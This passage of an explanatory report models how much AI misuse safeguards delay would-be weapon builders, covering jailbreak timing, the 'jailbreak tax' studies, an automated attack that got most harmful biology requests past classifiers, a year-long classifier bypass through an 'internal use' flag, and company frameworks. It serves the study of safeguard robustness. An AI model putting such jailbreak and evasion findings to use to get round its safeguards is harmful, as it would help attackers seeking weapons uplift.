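| 1 month | 60 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 30 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10 | 20% | 2% |

We can simplify by treating the time lost to safeguards as a fixed amount. Someone who loses two months out of twelve then has the same chance of success as someone with ten months and an unguarded model, which is 16.7% if the chance rises in a straight line between the durations in the table. People whose remaining time with the model would help them less than working without AI do as well as they would have without it. A month of full-time work is 160 hours. The expected numbers of successes per year are:

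| | 1-month attempts | 3-month attempts | 12-month attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Unguarded model | 0.60 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 4.10 |
| Safeguards that cost 10 hours | 0.56 | 1.46 | 1.99 | 4.01 |
| Safeguards that cost 2 months | 0.06 | 0.30 | 1.67 | 2.03 |

Safeguards that take up two months of an attacker's time halve the expected successes and reduce the uplift from 3.69 to 1.62. They remove all the uplift for people who give up after a month, but hardly affect the ten people who work for a year, who account for 82% of the remaining successes. To reduce these ten people's chances to what they would be without AI, the safeguards would have to take up ten and a half months.

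Safeguards that cost ten hours prevent only about one success in fifty.

### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They accept that some are false, but say a developer can choose the model's inputs so that the errors overstate the risk. The second column lists ways each assumption could instead cause the model to understate the risk.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
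|---|---|
| An attempt needs at least two weeks to succeed | Someone who lacks only one piece of information succeeds sooner |
| The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | News that AI can help leads more people to try |
| Attempts are independent | One shared jailbreak helps many attackers at once |
| AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | The model suggests a more damaging attack |
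| Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded model | They find ways to do without the answers that are hardest to get |
| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | They collect months of answers on the day a jailbreak appears |

The second assumption can matter more than the safeguards. If the guarded model in the example attracted another 100 people like the first 100, the expected number of successes with two-month safeguards would be 4.06, almost as many as the original 100 people would have with an unguarded model.

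The experts' inputs are also very uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, which discusses the company's August 2026 assessment of its own models, cites estimates from 1 in 50 per decade down to 1 in 20,000, a 400-fold range, for a catastrophe caused by a new kind of biological weapon. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model and warn against relying on it where the conclusion depends on its details. They also warn that a developer who makes every input pessimistic risks "crying wolf".

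### Correcting the estimate within a month

Because safeguards can fail after release, the developer keeps testing them while the model is available. If it forecasts that the risk will exceed its limit, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month response time arbitrarily, but they describe how to check whether it is short enough. They simulate a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because attackers still need time to finish their projects, so a one-month response is fast enough in that simulation. It would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a case the researchers leave for future work.

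In the invented example, losing two-month safeguards would eventually raise expected successes from 2.03 to 4.1 a year, so one month at the higher rate would add about 0.17. The increase could be larger if attackers used that month to collect answers for later.

In practice, responding to an attack can take less or more than a month. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make CBRN weapons. The company could often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but expected to need weeks or months if an attack called for a new type of defence. Under the one-month rule, it might then have to restrict access while it developed the new defence.

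The safety case also depends on the safeguards running. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed that traffic from suppliers of human feedback had bypassed its biology classifiers for almost a year because it carried an "internal use" flag. The traffic included 133 million exchanges involving about 50,000 people. These people needed no effort to get past the classifiers, regardless of how long a red team would have taken.

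### The ten-hours objection

Critics of current safeguards argue that ten hours of jailbreaking is trivial for anyone serious about building a weapon. A six-month project takes about 1,000 hours of full-time work, so ten more hours would add 1%. The worked example supports the objection, and the UK AI Security Institute's experts have broken several companies' safeguards in under ten hours.

One reply is that these are expert hours, while the safety case is about novices. A novice may need far longer to develop a jailbreak and may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge needed at least 40 rounds of feedback to answer the sixth of the eight questions, even with instant grading. But a novice who finds a working jailbreak on a forum doesn't have to develop one.

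Attackers may also need more time for each new question after their first successful jailbreak. The four people who answered all eight questions in the challenge took at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Even after answering seven questions, they needed at least three more hours for the last. If an attacker spent ten hours on a first jailbreak and three hours on each of 50 questions, the total would be 160 hours, or a month of full-time work. In the worked example, a month's delay reduces expected successes from 4.1 to 2.8. But the challenge used an early classifier, and a better jailbreak might work on new questions without further effort.

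All those attempts give the provider more chances to notice the attacker. The uplift model counts a ban as lost time, but a report to the police could end the project. Suppose the safeguards delay attackers by only ten hours, but monitoring leads the police to stop half of all projects. Expected successes would fall from 4.01 to about 2.0, roughly the same as with a two-month delay. Detection could also stop the people willing to work for a year, whom delay hardly affects. This argument depends on how well the monitoring works, and companies publish little about that.

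Safeguards may also deter people from starting. But those easiest to deter are probably the least persistent. If 20 of the 60 people who would have given up after a month never started, expected successes would fall by only about 0.2.

The ten-hour figure also doesn't apply to every AI model. Timm and colleagues found that some companies' safeguards take much more effort to break than others. Developers can make their filters stricter if they accept blocking more legitimate requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. One company's stricter filters protect less if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

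The replies about detection and repeated work depend on attackers needing help for a long time. In its 2025 report, Anthropic expects a novice to need answers to dozens of queries over weeks or months. Mowshowitz agrees that sustained help is probably more dangerous, but argues that a single conversation could also provide substantial uplift to an attacker stuck on a particular problem. For that attacker, the time to a first useful answer matters more than the time to a universal jailbreak.

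### The jailbreak tax

Ten hours would matter less if the jailbreak also made the model much less capable. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define this loss as the fraction of the model's normal accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly but only 60% after a jailbreak, the tax is 25%. To measure it, the team needed questions with known answers. These are hard to get for weapons, so they made models refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, broke those refusals with eight kinds of attack, and marked the answers. They excluded refusals from the accuracy figure so that an attack that often failed wouldn't appear to make the model less capable.

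The tax varied greatly between attacks that were about equally good at getting an answer. Some barely reduced the model's performance, while one lowered its accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. The tax was no smaller for more capable models in these tests.

In a small 2025 trial, Anthropic found that a jailbroken model helped people much less than an unguarded one. It gave 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight could use only internet search, eight also had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with internet search, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily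 have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic cautioned against applying the result to all jailbreaks.

Newer models lose much less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Many of the jailbreaks came from bounty participants and government experts who had attacked deployed safeguards. The average tax was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it could reason at length before answering. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every set than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

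The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. On the three models protected by Anthropic's classifiers, the attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers. Versions that were better at evading the classifier did not reduce accuracy further, so attackers didn't have to accept less useful answers in exchange for better evasion.

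The tax remains for some kinds of work. Across the models, it averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, the tax averaged 40% across a selection of the jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of phrasing the questions and counted the best result for each jailbreak. A novice who doesn't know the right answers couldn't choose the best phrasing as reliably, so they might face a higher tax.

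In the worked example, the tax reduces what attackers gain from the model. If safeguards take attackers ten hours to bypass and the jailbroken model gives 33.1% less uplift, expected successes fall from 4.01 to about 2.8. If it gives 7.7% less, they fall only to 3.7. These figures assume that uplift falls in proportion to exam scores, which nobody has shown. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for leading models not rely on jailbreaks meaningfully reducing capability.

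### Thresholds in company frameworks

Company frameworks could state how many hours or dollars an attacker should need to defeat a safeguard, but Anthropic and OpenAI word their standards differently. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said it was "difficult to identify a quantitative or precise target" for robustness because nobody could estimate the risk from real-world statistics. It instead required "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm.

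The report did include one measurable expectation. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than 1 day in every 5 to 10. At that limit, someone working for a year would have between 37 and 73 days of access. This would seriously hinder a person who needs advice every day, but not one who can save up questions and ask them all at once.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 mainly distinguishes types of attacker. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require safeguards that are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking".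 For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, even well-resourced groups should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic's example is a group with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.

These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. Its own plan for the known weapons includes classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Testers could check this by running the same attacks on the old and new classifiers. But the old classifiers may become easier to break as attackers improve, so new ones could meet the standard while taking less effort to break than the old ones did at their release.

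Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with high-risk capabilities until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". This basic rule does not specify an amount of effort or a type of attacker. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the misuse measures good directions but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal requirements, including those of the EU's AI Act. In it, the company says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks.

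A developer could use the uplift model to convert a limit on harm into a required amount of attacker effort. If the limit in the worked example were one expected success a year, including those that would happen without AI, the safeguards would have to delay attackers by a little over seven months. But if five of the ten attackers who work for a year gave up after three months instead, a delay of just under three months would be enough. A red team can measure the delay the safeguards cause, but the required delay depends on how many attackers would persist for a year, which the developer has to estimate from evidence about people.
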